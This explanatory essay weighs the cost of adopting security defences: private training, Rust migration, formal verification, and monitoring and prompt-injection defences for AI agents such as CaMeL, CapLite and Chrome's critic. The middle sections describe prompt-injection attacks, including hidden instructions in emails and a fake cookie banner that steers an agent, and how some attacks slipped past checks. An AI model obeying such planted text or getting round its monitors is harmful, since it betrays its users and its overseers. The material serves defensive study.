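In differentially private training, clipping the gradients takes more memory and computation because the computer has to process each one separately instead of just adding them up. Adding noise then makes every update less accurate. A larger batch helps because the noise is divided by the batch size, but halving the noise this way means computing twice as many gradients. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to train a smaller model or train it for fewer steps.

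In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, from scratch with differential privacy. The training guarantees that adding or removing one sequence of 1,024 tokens changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most *e*², about 7.4, except for a very small chance that the guarantee fails. Google prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of passages from its training data and detected no sign that the model had memorised the rest.

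The loss of capability was large. VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of about the same size that Google trained without this protection. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing would get about 25%, VaultGemma scored 26% and Gemma 3 1B scored 38%. The gap was smaller on PIQA, which asks two-choice questions about everyday physical situations. VaultGemma scored 68%, against about 74% for Gemma 3 1B and about 71% for the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Google judged that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

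Researchers may close some of that gap by using computation better, but probably not all of it, because the method is supposed to limit what the model learns from any single document. That limit applies equally to a home address and to an obscure but harmless piece of history. The model can still learn a fact repeated across many documents, which is good for general knowledge but means the guarantee does not cover a secret that many people have copied.

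Developers can often make up for a slowdown by adding computers, but a company selling a leading model can't make up for VaultGemma's five-year lag in capability that way. It can instead use partial substitutes that sacrifice less capability, such as removing duplicates and personal information from the training data. These give no mathematical guarantee of privacy, but few customers are likely to accept VaultGemma's scores to get one.

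### Paying for an expensive monitor

OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's tool use looks like a clear exception to the 10% rule, because it has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's own alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and the monitoring as an additional layer, so the company accepted substantial overhead for a secondary safeguard.

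It gives no percentage, however, and "significant" could mean almost anything. Google also wrote of a "substantial commitment of computing resources" for the hardened C++ library, which has an overhead of 0.3%. For companies of this size, a fraction of a percent can mean a great many machines. The monitoring may add 30% to OpenAI's computation per task, or it may add 3%, in which case the rule would still hold.

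Extra computation also doesn't always cause a slowdown. A program has to wait for the result of a bounds check before it continues, but a monitor can run on separate machines while the agent keeps working. The developer might pay for a lot of extra computation while its customers notice hardly any delay, so it can accept a much larger overhead than the maker of a web browser could. This doesn't work for a check that must approve an action before the agent takes it.

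Even if the overhead is well above 10%, the adoption condition can explain the decision. The potential harm was unusually large. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had also just exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls on training and testing, which presumably made the benefit of monitoring easier to believe in.

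OpenAI had already done some of the engineering for the external monitor, which it based on the one it uses for its own staff's work with Astra. In that internal system, an alert pages a person who can stop the task. OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards for that internal use, and the company paused noncompliant internal work until it complied. Running the system for customers still cost a lot.

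OpenAI also limited its monitoring costs by monitoring only tasks that use tools, where the model can do more than write text. Anthropic's cascade and compilers that drop redundant checks also save computation by running checks selectively. A check that takes a lot of computation is more practical when the developer has a reliable way to decide when to run it that takes little computation itself.

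The 10% rule therefore describes fairly well how much overhead makers of ordinary software would accept in 2013 for protection whose benefit they could rarely see. It is less useful for predicting what a developer will accept when the alternative is to delay its best model. Most companies that build on such models are closer to the position of the ordinary software makers. For example, a customer-service chatbot that can only look up opening hours can do little harm, so its builder may find even a 10% increase in running cost hard to justify.

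## Integration cost: fitting a defence into an existing system

A defence can be fast enough and still go unused because it doesn't fit existing software, as happened with Write Integrity Testing. Researchers trying to make C memory-safe ran into this problem of integration cost (*I* in the adoption condition) more than twenty years ago.

### Making C safe

An ordinary C pointer holds only an address and doesn't record where the array it points into ends. *Cyclone* (Jim, Morrisett and colleagues, 2002) describes a dialect of C with *fat pointers*, which hold the addresses of the array's start, its end and the current position. A programmer declares one by writing `?` instead of `*`, and the compiler inserts bounds checks. To stop programs from using memory after freeing it, Cyclone releases memory in groups called regions, and programmers annotate functions to show which region a pointer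 belongs to.

Jim and colleagues ported twelve C programs and had to change 1,452 of their 18,627 lines, or 8%. Nearly a third of the changes only replaced `*` with `?`. But at the same rate, a million-line program would need about 80,000 changed lines, and each change could break working code. The ported web server ran about as fast as the original, while the program that slowed down most took nearly three times as long.

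Even small departures from C made programs harder to port. In a C `switch` statement, which chooses among several cases, the program continues into the next case unless the programmer writes `break`. Cyclone's designers thought this was a mistake and reversed the rule. Anyone porting a program then had to inspect every `switch`, so the designers went back to C's version.

CCured, from Berkeley, needed far fewer changes. It analyses a whole program to work out which pointers need bounds, so the programmer doesn't have to mark them. In *CCured in the Real World*, Condit, Harren and colleagues (2003) made about 200 changes to sendmail, a mail server with 105,000 lines of code, and produced a version protected against memory errors.

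Libraries remained difficult. A library compiled without CCured is built for pointers that contain only an address, so it can't use pointers that also carry bounds. Programmers therefore had to write wrappers, functions that convert data on its way into and out of the library. For one file server, the biggest difficulty was writing a 70-line wrapper for a single library function. Condit and colleagues later found a way to keep the bounds in a separate structure, so that a program could pass its data directly to the library, but the bounds could become wrong if the library changed the data. For bind, a program that looks up internet addresses, they marked 380 type conversions that CCured couldn't verify as trusted and left them for a person to review.

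In *Survey of Language Level Memory Safety*, Guo, Yang and colleagues attribute the limited use of fat pointers in C dialects to the extensive source changes they require. Run-time overhead must have mattered too, since CCured slowed bind by as much as 81%, far over the 10% threshold. But Rust, which many companies now use, also represents some pointers as fat pointers. The mechanism was acceptable in code written for it from the start, and the main difficulty was fitting it to millions of lines of existing code.

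### Rust, one component at a time

Rust also builds on Cyclone's approach to freeing memory. Each object has an owner, and the compiler makes sure that nothing uses the object after its owner has released it. Rust seems even harder to integrate than Cyclone, because existing C++ has to be completely rewritten. Mozilla, which sponsored Rust's development, avoided rewriting everything at once by replacing parts of its Firefox browser one at a time.

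The first Rust component in Firefox, in 2016, was a parser for media files. Mozilla's *Shipping Rust in Firefox* (2016) explains that it chose the parser because video files are complicated and come from untrusted sources, and attackers had used them to exploit memory bugs. The parser was also small, and engineers could check that it gave the same results as the C++ code it replaced. The change still threatened to create work for people outside Mozilla. A commenter pointed out that Linux distributions such as Fedora build Firefox from source and had no Rust compiler in their repositories. Mozilla left the Rust code optional for the time being and worked with the distributions to add a compiler.

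Stylo, the component that works out how each element of a web page should look, followed a year later. It replaced about 160,000 lines of C++, according to the Rust Blog's *Fearless Concurrency in Firefox Quantum* (2017). *Boiling the Ocean, Incrementally* (2017), written by one of Stylo's engineers, explains why it was built into the existing engine. Mozilla's larger plan had been Servo, a complete new browser engine in Rust. But a browser has to display every page ever written, and reimplementing all the features and quirks would probably have taken thousands of engineer-years. So a team that began with two people fitted Servo's styling code into the old engine, even though there was no clean boundary between the two. The work took about two years.

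Stylo's main attraction was speed. It could use all of a computer's cores, which Mozilla's engineers had thought too risky in C++, because Rust's rules also prevent many of the errors that occur when several cores work on the same data. Rust's `unsafe` keyword helped as well. It marks code where the programmer may override the safety checks, so people could build real products before the language had a safe way to do everything. However, someone has to review that code carefully.

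### Android's new code

Google has applied the piecemeal approach to a whole operating system. Since about 2019, Android's developers have been moving new work to memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old C and C++ alone except for bug fixes. Much unsafe code remains, but Google concluded that the problem is "overwhelmingly with new code", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The reasoning, set out by Google (2024), is that people keep finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so those in any given piece of code decay exponentially:

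density at age *t* = density when new × *e*^(−*t*/*L*)

Here *L* is the average lifetime of a vulnerability. If *L* is 2.5 years, five-year-old code has *e*^(−2), or about 14%, of the vulnerability density it had when new, so it is 7.4 times safer per line. With the longer lifetimes that researchers measured in open-source projects, the factor is 3.4. Rewriting an old line in Rust therefore removes between a seventh and a third as many vulnerabilities as writing a new line in Rust prevents. Rewriting also means replacing code that already works, while the new line has to be written anyway.

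Google simulated a code base that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to switch languages for new code. In the simulation, vulnerabilities fell substantially even while the amount of unsafe code was still growing. Android has seen a similar decline, with memory-safety faults falling from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, when Google projected 36 such faults for the full year. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time.

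The decay formula describes only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, so old code that nobody examines can look safer than it is. When Jim and colleagues ported their twelve programs to Cyclone, they found out-of-bounds accesses in three, including one from the mid-1980s. The average is still a good guide for Android, which many people examine, but not necessarily for a neglected library.

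The strategy also depends on old and new code calling each other easily. Google therefore built tools to connect Rust with C++ and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for similar work. CCured's users had to write much of their own connecting code.

### How much of the improvement is due to Rust?

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++. The Rust figure rests on a single bug in five million lines, a buffer overflow in an image library that developers caught before release. The raw numbers give a ratio of 5,000, but Vander Stoep claims only that the density is more than 1,000 times lower, so a few missed bugs wouldn't affect the conclusion much.

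The Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to search it. They may have missed several vulnerabilities, perhaps many, but it's hard to believe they missed thousands. There is also a known mechanism, since the compiler rejects most of these errors and only about 4% of the Rust code is in `unsafe` sections. Choosing easier projects for Rust could explain at most a small part of a thousandfold difference.

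The productivity results are more open to doubt. Developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes also spent around 25% less time in code review and needed about 20% fewer revisions. Vander Stoep compared only changes by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages, and followed the trends over several years.

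None of that controls for which code people chose to write in Rust. A new component with a clean interface is a good candidate, while a fix deep inside an old C++ system usually has to stay in C++, where one change can break code written fifteen years ago. The Rust changes would probably have been easier in either language. The developers who volunteered for Rust may also have been better than average, or more careful because the language was new to them.

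Rust's rollback rate kept falling even as the amount of new Rust overtook new C++, which counts against this explanation. If Android's developers had simply moved the easy work first, Rust's advantage should have shrunk as it took over more of the harder work. A better test would have the same developers build similar features in both languages, with the language assigned at random. Without such a test, it seems safe to say that Rust did not slow Android's developers down once they had learned it, but it is harder to say how much it sped them up.

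### Translation by AI

Applying a defence to new code first is slow. In a 2026 talk, Rebert asked on a slide how long the industry's move to memory safety would take, and gave the answer "2060?" On a later slide, Rebert suggested that AI might accelerate software work by 10 to 100 times, and changed the date to "2035?"

Both dates have question marks, and neither comes with a method. Going from 34 years to nine is less than a fourfold speed-up, whereas speeding up all the work tenfold would finish it before 2030. Perhaps Rebert expects the work to speed up gradually. Or perhaps translation isn't the main bottleneck, because someone still has to test the new code and get thousands of independent projects to accept it.

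Rebert also described a future in which AI manages "the Great Rewrite" but some gaps remain. Operating systems and firmware have to deal with hardware that no programming language can control. A browser's JavaScript engine generates machine code as it runs, so rewriting the engine in Rust would not make all of that code safe. Some C and C++ would also survive, and the safe code would have to work with it.

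### How CaMeL handles a request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which gives a strong guarantee but requires developers to rebuild the agent that surrounds the model. This integration problem is much like Cyclone's.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the March invoice to the accountant, whose address is in Dana's last message. In an ordinary agent, one model reads the message and also decides what to do next. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The trusted model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the message. It writes a short program, something like this:

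```
message = get_last_email(sender="Dana")
address = ask_reader("the accountant's address", message)
invoice = find_file("March invoice")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. At the second line, it passes the message to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. If the message contains a hidden instruction to forward every invoice to a stranger, the quarantined model may read it. But the program has no step that forwards every invoice, and neither the message nor the model can add one.

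The attacker might still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, so the interpreter labels every value with its origin and keeps the labels as values move through the program. Here, `address` is labelled as coming from an email, and `invoice` as coming from the user's private files. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. A cautious policy might let private files go only to people the user has named. The interpreter would then stop and ask the user to confirm the address.

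Someone has to write those policies for every tool that could do damage. The tools also need clearly defined inputs and outputs, or the interpreter has nothing meaningful to label.

### What CaMeL costs

The most extensive measurements come from an unfavourable setting. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL and several later defences on 15 open-weight models, nearly all small enough for a single good graphics card. CaMeL's designers had mainly large hosted models in mind. The tests came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks.

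In the other defences, the model also writes something for ordinary code to enforce. In Progent it writes a set of permissions, in IPIGuard a graph of planned tool calls, and in DRIFT a planned sequence with a checklist. The results are averages over all the models:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
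| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped all but 20 of 13,935 attacks. But it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent and used more than three times as many tokens. Much of this was because the small models wrote faulty code. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of the final programs would not run, and with one model 68% would not. CaMeL prompts the model for a corrected version up to ten times, which uses more tokens. A leading hosted model writes much better code, so it would probably lose far fewer tasks.

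Xu and colleagues propose CapLite, a design that does not require the model to write a program. Ordinary code uses each tool's name, description and list of inputs to work out whether the tool can change anything, and which inputs determine who or what it affects. CapLite then blocks any change unless the user's request states those inputs exactly. In the invoice example, the user never typed the accountant's address, so CapLite would have to ask.

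That rule makes CapLite less capable than CaMeL in some ways, since it can't repeat an action for every item in a list it has just read. But its policy comes from descriptions that the tools already have. For an application builder with fifty tools, this could matter more than the lower token use.

### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL fits even less easily around computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate a mouse and keyboard. A policy can restrict who receives an email because `send_email` has a field for the recipient, but the effect of `click(x, y)` depends on what is at that point on the screen. The trusted model also has to write its program without seeing the screen.

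Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL by having the trusted model plan for many possible screens in advance. The program queries the quarantined model about the screen, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and follows a different branch depending on the answer. These programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of the plan goes unused in any run.

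Foerster and colleagues report that this agent keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 62 of the 109 tasks it had apparently completed without the defence. But it had five attempts at each task, so a customer would get that result only if someone could pick out the successful attempt. On the first attempt it completed 31 tasks, or 28%, which is closer to what a customer would experience.

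The extra computation was more tolerable, as the defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one. The same team's adaptation of Microsoft's FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it calls the planning model at every step and resends the whole history each time. Foerster and colleagues left out both systems' data policies, so these figures cover only the protection against added instructions.

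Without such policies, an attacker can still choose which of the program's branches runs. In one attack, an advertisement looked like a cookie banner. The program already contained a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site, even though no one had added an instruction. Foerster and colleagues tried having a second model check the first model's answers, but their attacks got past that check too.

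### When the next step depends on the data

Some tasks don't fit CaMeL, whichever planning model it uses, because its security depends on never following instructions from a message. If a user asks an agent to work through the to-do list in Anna's email, the trusted model can't write the program without first reading the email. But if it does, the email's author is effectively writing the program, and the security guarantee no longer holds.

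Many tasks are less extreme. A request to check the weather and then book either the park or the hall depends on outside data but has only two possible outcomes, so the program can include both. Foerster and colleagues think many tasks that seem unpredictable are like this. They found that performance depended mostly on how well the planning model anticipated problems, which suggests that better models will help. The to-do list would remain difficult because it could contain anything.

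Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that existing benchmarks understate the problem because the user's request usually specifies the whole task, so a defence can do well by ignoring everything the agent reads. Their own benchmark includes tasks where the agent is supposed to act on what it finds, such as following a configuration file. None of the eight defences they tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Those that most restricted the agent's actions sometimes tripled the cost, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

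An application builder could still use CaMeL selectively, as Mozilla used Rust. Paying invoices is a much better place to start than a general assistant, because the steps are predictable, the tools are clearly defined and the task involves money.

### Chrome's partial version

Google's Chrome team kept some of CaMeL's separation but gave up the fixed plan. In Chrome's agent, the planning model reads web pages and decides on each action as it goes, so it can handle tasks that depend on what it finds. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the proposed action serves the user's goal. Parker explains that the critic receives only information about the action, not the page, so instructions on the page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner tries again and can hand the task back to the user after repeated rejections.

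Chrome's protection is weaker than CaMeL's. In CaMeL, a planted instruction cannot add a step, but in Chrome it can take over the planner, and the critic then has to detect the attack from limited information. An order for fifty laptops during a search for a T-shirt should be easy to catch, but an order for a T-shirt from a fraudulent shop is harder because it looks very much like what the user asked for.

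Some of Chrome's other checks use fixed rules. If the model generates a web address, which could send private information to an attacker, the browser allows it only if it is already a known public address. Chrome's team also designed a system that separates the sites an agent may read from those where it may click and type. The first release tracked only a single set of sites, because the team wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tightening them.

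The critic was much easier to integrate than CaMeL would have been. It runs after the planner and needs no program or data labels, and neither websites nor users have to change anything. Google gave up a guarantee in exchange for something it could put into a browser that billions of people use, which was probably a reasonable choice for a general-purpose browsing agent.

### Attached and retrained defences

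Chrome's critic is an attached defence, meaning it works with a finished model. The team also uses a retrained defence, in which Gemini is adversarially trained on known prompt injections.

Retraining a model protects the applications built on it without any work from their builders, and it adds no step to each request. But it takes longer than updating a filter, and it may change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks, so the developer has to test the whole model again. Retraining also doesn't guarantee protection, because the model still reads the attacker's text and may follow it.

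Attached defences vary much more in how much work they take to integrate. A filter on inputs and outputs connects to the system at only two points, and it can often stay in place when the developer changes the model. A probe depends on the activations of one model, so a new model needs a new probe. CaMeL is also an attached defence, since it can use ordinary models without retraining them, but it requires changes to nearly everything else in the agent. The work of integration therefore depends more on how many parts of the system have to change than on whether the defence is attached.

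AI developers have one advantage over people who maintain C++ code. Android's strategy is designed for old code that will stay in use for many years, but the developer of a hosted model can replace the entire model, and every product that uses it gets the new version's safety training at once. Filters can be changed even faster. Chrome's critic is similarly easy to replace because the browser updates itself.

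Mozilla replaced one dangerous component, its media parser, with a safer one, but a developer can't do the same inside a model because a neural network has no separate part that handles untrusted text. Developers can add defences piece by piece only in the software around the model, where the tools and permissions are.

Open-weight models are harder still, because nobody can recall the copies. A developer can build better protection into its next model, much as Android's developers write new code in Rust. But unlike Android's old code, a released model doesn't get safer with age, and attackers can keep using a newly discovered jailbreak against every copy whose owner hasn't added a defence.

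## Specification and proof: why formal guarantees cover so few systems

Formal methods need a specification, an exact statement of what the whole program must do, just as CaMeL needs written policies. Programmers rarely prove their programs correct because proofs have taken an enormous amount of work, and because much of what people want from software, especially from AI, is hard to specify.

### What a proof covers

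This short program finds the largest number in a list `a` of `n` numbers:

```
best = a[0]
for i from 1 to n - 1:
    if a[i] > best:
        best = a[i]
return best
```

A first attempt at a specification might require the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. But a program that added up the absolute values of the numbers would also pass. The specification must therefore also require that the result is in the list, and assume that the list isn't empty, because otherwise `a[0]` doesn't exist.

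The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program goes round the loop. Here the invariant is that `best` is the largest number examined so far. This is true at the start, when the program has examined only `a[0]`. Each step keeps it true, because the program replaces `best` exactly when the new number is larger. By the end the program has examined the whole list, so `best` is the largest number in it.

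This argument covers every list of every length. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing can't do that because it tries only some of the possible inputs. But the proof doesn't cover how long the program takes, whether the compiler translates it correctly, or whether the largest number is what anyone needed. If the list contains temperatures and a broken sensor reports 9,999 degrees, the program returns 9,999, which meets the specification but isn't a real temperature.

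### Proving a kernel correct

The best-known proof about a practical program is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate with each other. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the first complete proof, in 2009, covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and was 200,000 lines long. Designing, building and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, though the group thought it could repeat the work in fewer than ten.

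About 20 of those person-years went into the proof. In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that this is half a person-day per line of C. The team wrote the top-level specification of the kernel's behaviour in only about four person-months, probably because kernel developers largely agree on what a kernel should do.

Verification also found 144 bugs in the C code, beyond the 16 that testing and early use had found.

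Changing the kernel after it had been verified took a lot of work. In one example from Donaldson's *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a new way for programs to reply to messages took about a person-year to re-verify, although it changed less than 5% of the code. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted in 1979 that verification would not keep up with real programs because they change too often. Donaldson spent 12 years mainly on formal methods before switching to fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs until it fails. Fuzzing can't guarantee that a program is correct, but it worked on programs with millions of lines.

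These costs make proof worthwhile only for software whose failure would be very harmful. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorisation systems as the main examples.

### Checking designs at Amazon

Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), spent much less by checking designs instead of code. From 2011, some of its engineers described their designs in TLA+, a language based on simple logic and set theory. A description might be a few hundred lines long. A program called a model checker then searches every sequence of events that the description allows, up to a chosen system size, for one that breaks a stated rule, such as that the system never loses data it has guaranteed to keep.

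The designer of DynamoDB, an AWS database, took a couple of weeks to learn TLA+, a formal specification language, and describe the design in it. A model checker then found a serious bug in which a particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest example took 35 steps. The designer had already written detailed informal proofs and run extensive tests with simulated failures, and other engineers had reviewed the design and the code, but none of them had found the bug.

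By 2015, engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015). They typically got useful results within two or three weeks of starting to learn it. The engineers promoting TLA+ at first called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and avoided the word "formal". They told colleagues who asked that they did not know whether the finished code matched the verified design.

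The engineers who gave that account had championed the method, and they were probably too optimistic about how easily others would learn it. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once it spread beyond the first teams. AWS now also uses P, a language closer to how its programmers already think, and in 2023 it built a tool that compares the logs of running systems with their P specifications. The tool partly closes the gap between design and code. AWS reserves full proofs for critical security boundaries, such as Cedar, its language for access permissions.

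Model checking missed some failures because they broke no rule that engineers knew how to write. If a server slows down briefly, its clients may give up waiting and resend their requests, which slows it further and can leave it overloaded long after the original problem has gone. Every component follows its design, so a model checker has no single wrong step to find. In 2015 the AWS engineers knew of no feasible way to predict such failures from a model, although they have since turned to simulation.

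### What surveys blame

Survey respondents mostly blame the limited use of formal methods on training and tools. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* reports an informal survey of 31 people at nine American aerospace organisations, including Boeing, NASA and the US Army. The top barriers were education, tools and the industrial environment, which included contracts, schedules and staff changes.

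Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol invited 170 prominent experts to take part in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (2020), and 130 replied. The questionnaire listed 17 possible reasons why industry makes limited use of formal methods, and experts could choose up to 12. The most common choice was engineers' lack of training, at 71.5%. Two-thirds chose the limitations of academic tools, and as many chose poor integration with how companies develop products. Only 26.9% chose high cost without an immediate benefit, and 13.1% thought other approaches worked better.

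*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) reports an online survey of 216 people from industry and universities. Respondents generally found formal methods useful but hard to use, and the main challenges were scalability, skills and education.

For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers who used Dezyne, a commercial tool for verifying software in machines. The tool's vendor selected the candidates, and one of the researchers worked for the vendor. Even so, five of the seven engineers thought it possible to assess the quality of a complex system without formal methods, compared with 42% of Garavel's experts. Chiari and colleagues call the comparison purely indicative because they interviewed so few people.

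These surveys are better evidence of what frustrates supporters of formal methods than of why other developers don't use them. Most respondents knew the methods well, and many had built careers on them. Professors who teach formal methods may be too quick to conclude that too few people have studied them. Developers who considered formal methods and decided that testing was good enough might name cost as the main obstacle, but they probably weren't surveyed.

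The experts' questionnaire also had no option for the difficulty of deciding what to specify, though one Dezyne user described the main problem as whether you are modelling the right thing.

### Certified robustness

Neural networks can have formal guarantees too, though usually narrow ones. An attacker can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training makes this harder, but new attacks may still succeed. Certified robustness methods prove that no change below a certain size can alter the answer.

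One way to do this is to calculate how far a change could spread through each layer of the network, but the time and memory required make this impractical for large models. Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier because it only needs to run it:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *σ*.
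2. Classify every copy and take the most common answer.
3. Use the votes to calculate a radius *r* within which that majority answer cannot change.

The formula for the radius is

*r* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Here *p*₁ is the winning answer's share of the votes, lowered to allow for sampling error, and *p*₂ is the runner-up's share, raised for the same reason. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

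Suppose the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and *σ* is 0.5. After allowing for sampling error, 90% of the noisy copies come out as "stop sign" and 10% as "speed limit". Then

*r* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The method works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and most of the votes stay the same. A change of size 0.64 shifts the cloud by 1.28 standard deviations, which in the worst case is just enough to reduce the winner's share from 90% to 50%.

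The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has about 150,000 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a size of 0.64 allows each to change by only 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over a patch of ten by ten pixels can alter each value by less than 0.04, far less than a real sticker on a stop sign would.

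More noise can give a larger radius, but it also hides more of the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes and the vote becomes less decisive. Classifying a thousand copies also takes a thousand times as much computation as classifying one image. Splitting the work across many machines shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a robustness certificate doesn't show that a classifier's answer is right. It only gives a distance by which an image can change without changing the answer. A classifier that called every image a stop sign would get a certificate every time, because its answer would never change. If an attacker has already changed an image enough to fool a classifier, the wrong answer can have a certificate too.

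The certificate also applies only to the kind of change it was computed for. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixel values, so the rotated image may fall outside the radius even though it looks almost the same. These certificates don't cover an attacker who corrupts the training data or steals the model. An attacker who sees the certificates can even use them to avoid searching where no attack would succeed.

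Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate may not be better than no protection, because the word "guarantee" may persuade people to drop other precautions and leave them less safe overall. There is little evidence of how people would behave, since hardly anyone has deployed these certificates. The technical limits are reason enough not to rely on a certificate alone.

Guarantees that cover small input changes are even less suited to language models. Deleting one word turns a request for a bath bomb recipe into a request for a bomb recipe, and the two should get very different answers. A jailbreak may change the entire request, so a radius large enough to cover many jailbreaks would also cover harmless requests that the model should treat differently.

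### Why "harmful" has no specification

A safety specification for a chatbot might begin by requiring that, for every request, if the request is harmful, the reply does not help with it. This has the same form as the specification for finding the largest number, but "harmful" and "help", unlike "largest", have no exact definition that most people would accept.

Specifying safe behavior is difficult partly because the text of a request often doesn't contain the information needed to decide whether to answer it. A nurse, a worried parent and a poisoner could all use exactly the same words to ask what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, so no rule based only on the words can tell them apart.

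Developers must also decide how much help is too much. Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4 sets the limit somewhere between giving the formula for sarin and giving extended help with making weapons, and another developer could reasonably set it elsewhere. An attacker can also split a dangerous project into questions that each look innocent, so a definition of harm applied to one reply at a time would miss it.

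A developer could define a harmful request as one that its classifier flags, then prove that the system blocks every flagged request. The proof would be useful if it exposed a way around the filter, but the specification would now include the classifier's mistakes, so any harmful request the classifier missed would count as harmless.

Rules about an agent's actions are much easier to write. For example, a CaMeL policy lets private files go only to people the user has named. An engineer can state this rule exactly and prove that it holds, although it won't catch a user who names the wrong address or wants to use the agent to do harm. Proofs about permission systems such as Cedar show that this approach can work in a large commercial service.

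### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose extending proof to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The researchers argue that this approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate.

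Chiari and colleagues illustrate the idea with a very small example that involves no AI. They describe a car's cruise control in Dezyne and specify that it must never control the throttle while the driver is pressing a pedal. The tool proves this in a few seconds, but the description assumes that the pedal sensor works as specified. If the sensor fails to report a pressed pedal, the car can keep accelerating even though the proof is correct.

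In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that guaranteed safe AI has this problem on a much larger scale. Someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough, so the approach moves the problem without solving it. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to work out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposal with the models that structural engineers use for buildings and bridges, and notes that the proposal aims to go far beyond them. A supporter's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls Hatfield-Dodds's and Dickson's critiques the two most substantive.

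The strength of the objection depends on the system. A world model for cruise control only has to cover a few sensors and a throttle, and engineers can test how well it matches the car. For a general-purpose chatbot, the model would have to predict what millions of people do with the chatbot's advice. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks much more plausible for machines with limited jobs than for the assistants most people use.

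Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on similar ideas, and its plans have moved towards ordinary software. It cancelled the part of its programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership described widening another part into a set of mathematical tools for uses including software and hardware verification. ARIA later shifted the applied work from physical systems towards cybersecurity. Specifications are easier to write in these new areas, though the changes don't show that the original plan was impossible.

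### Proofs written by AI

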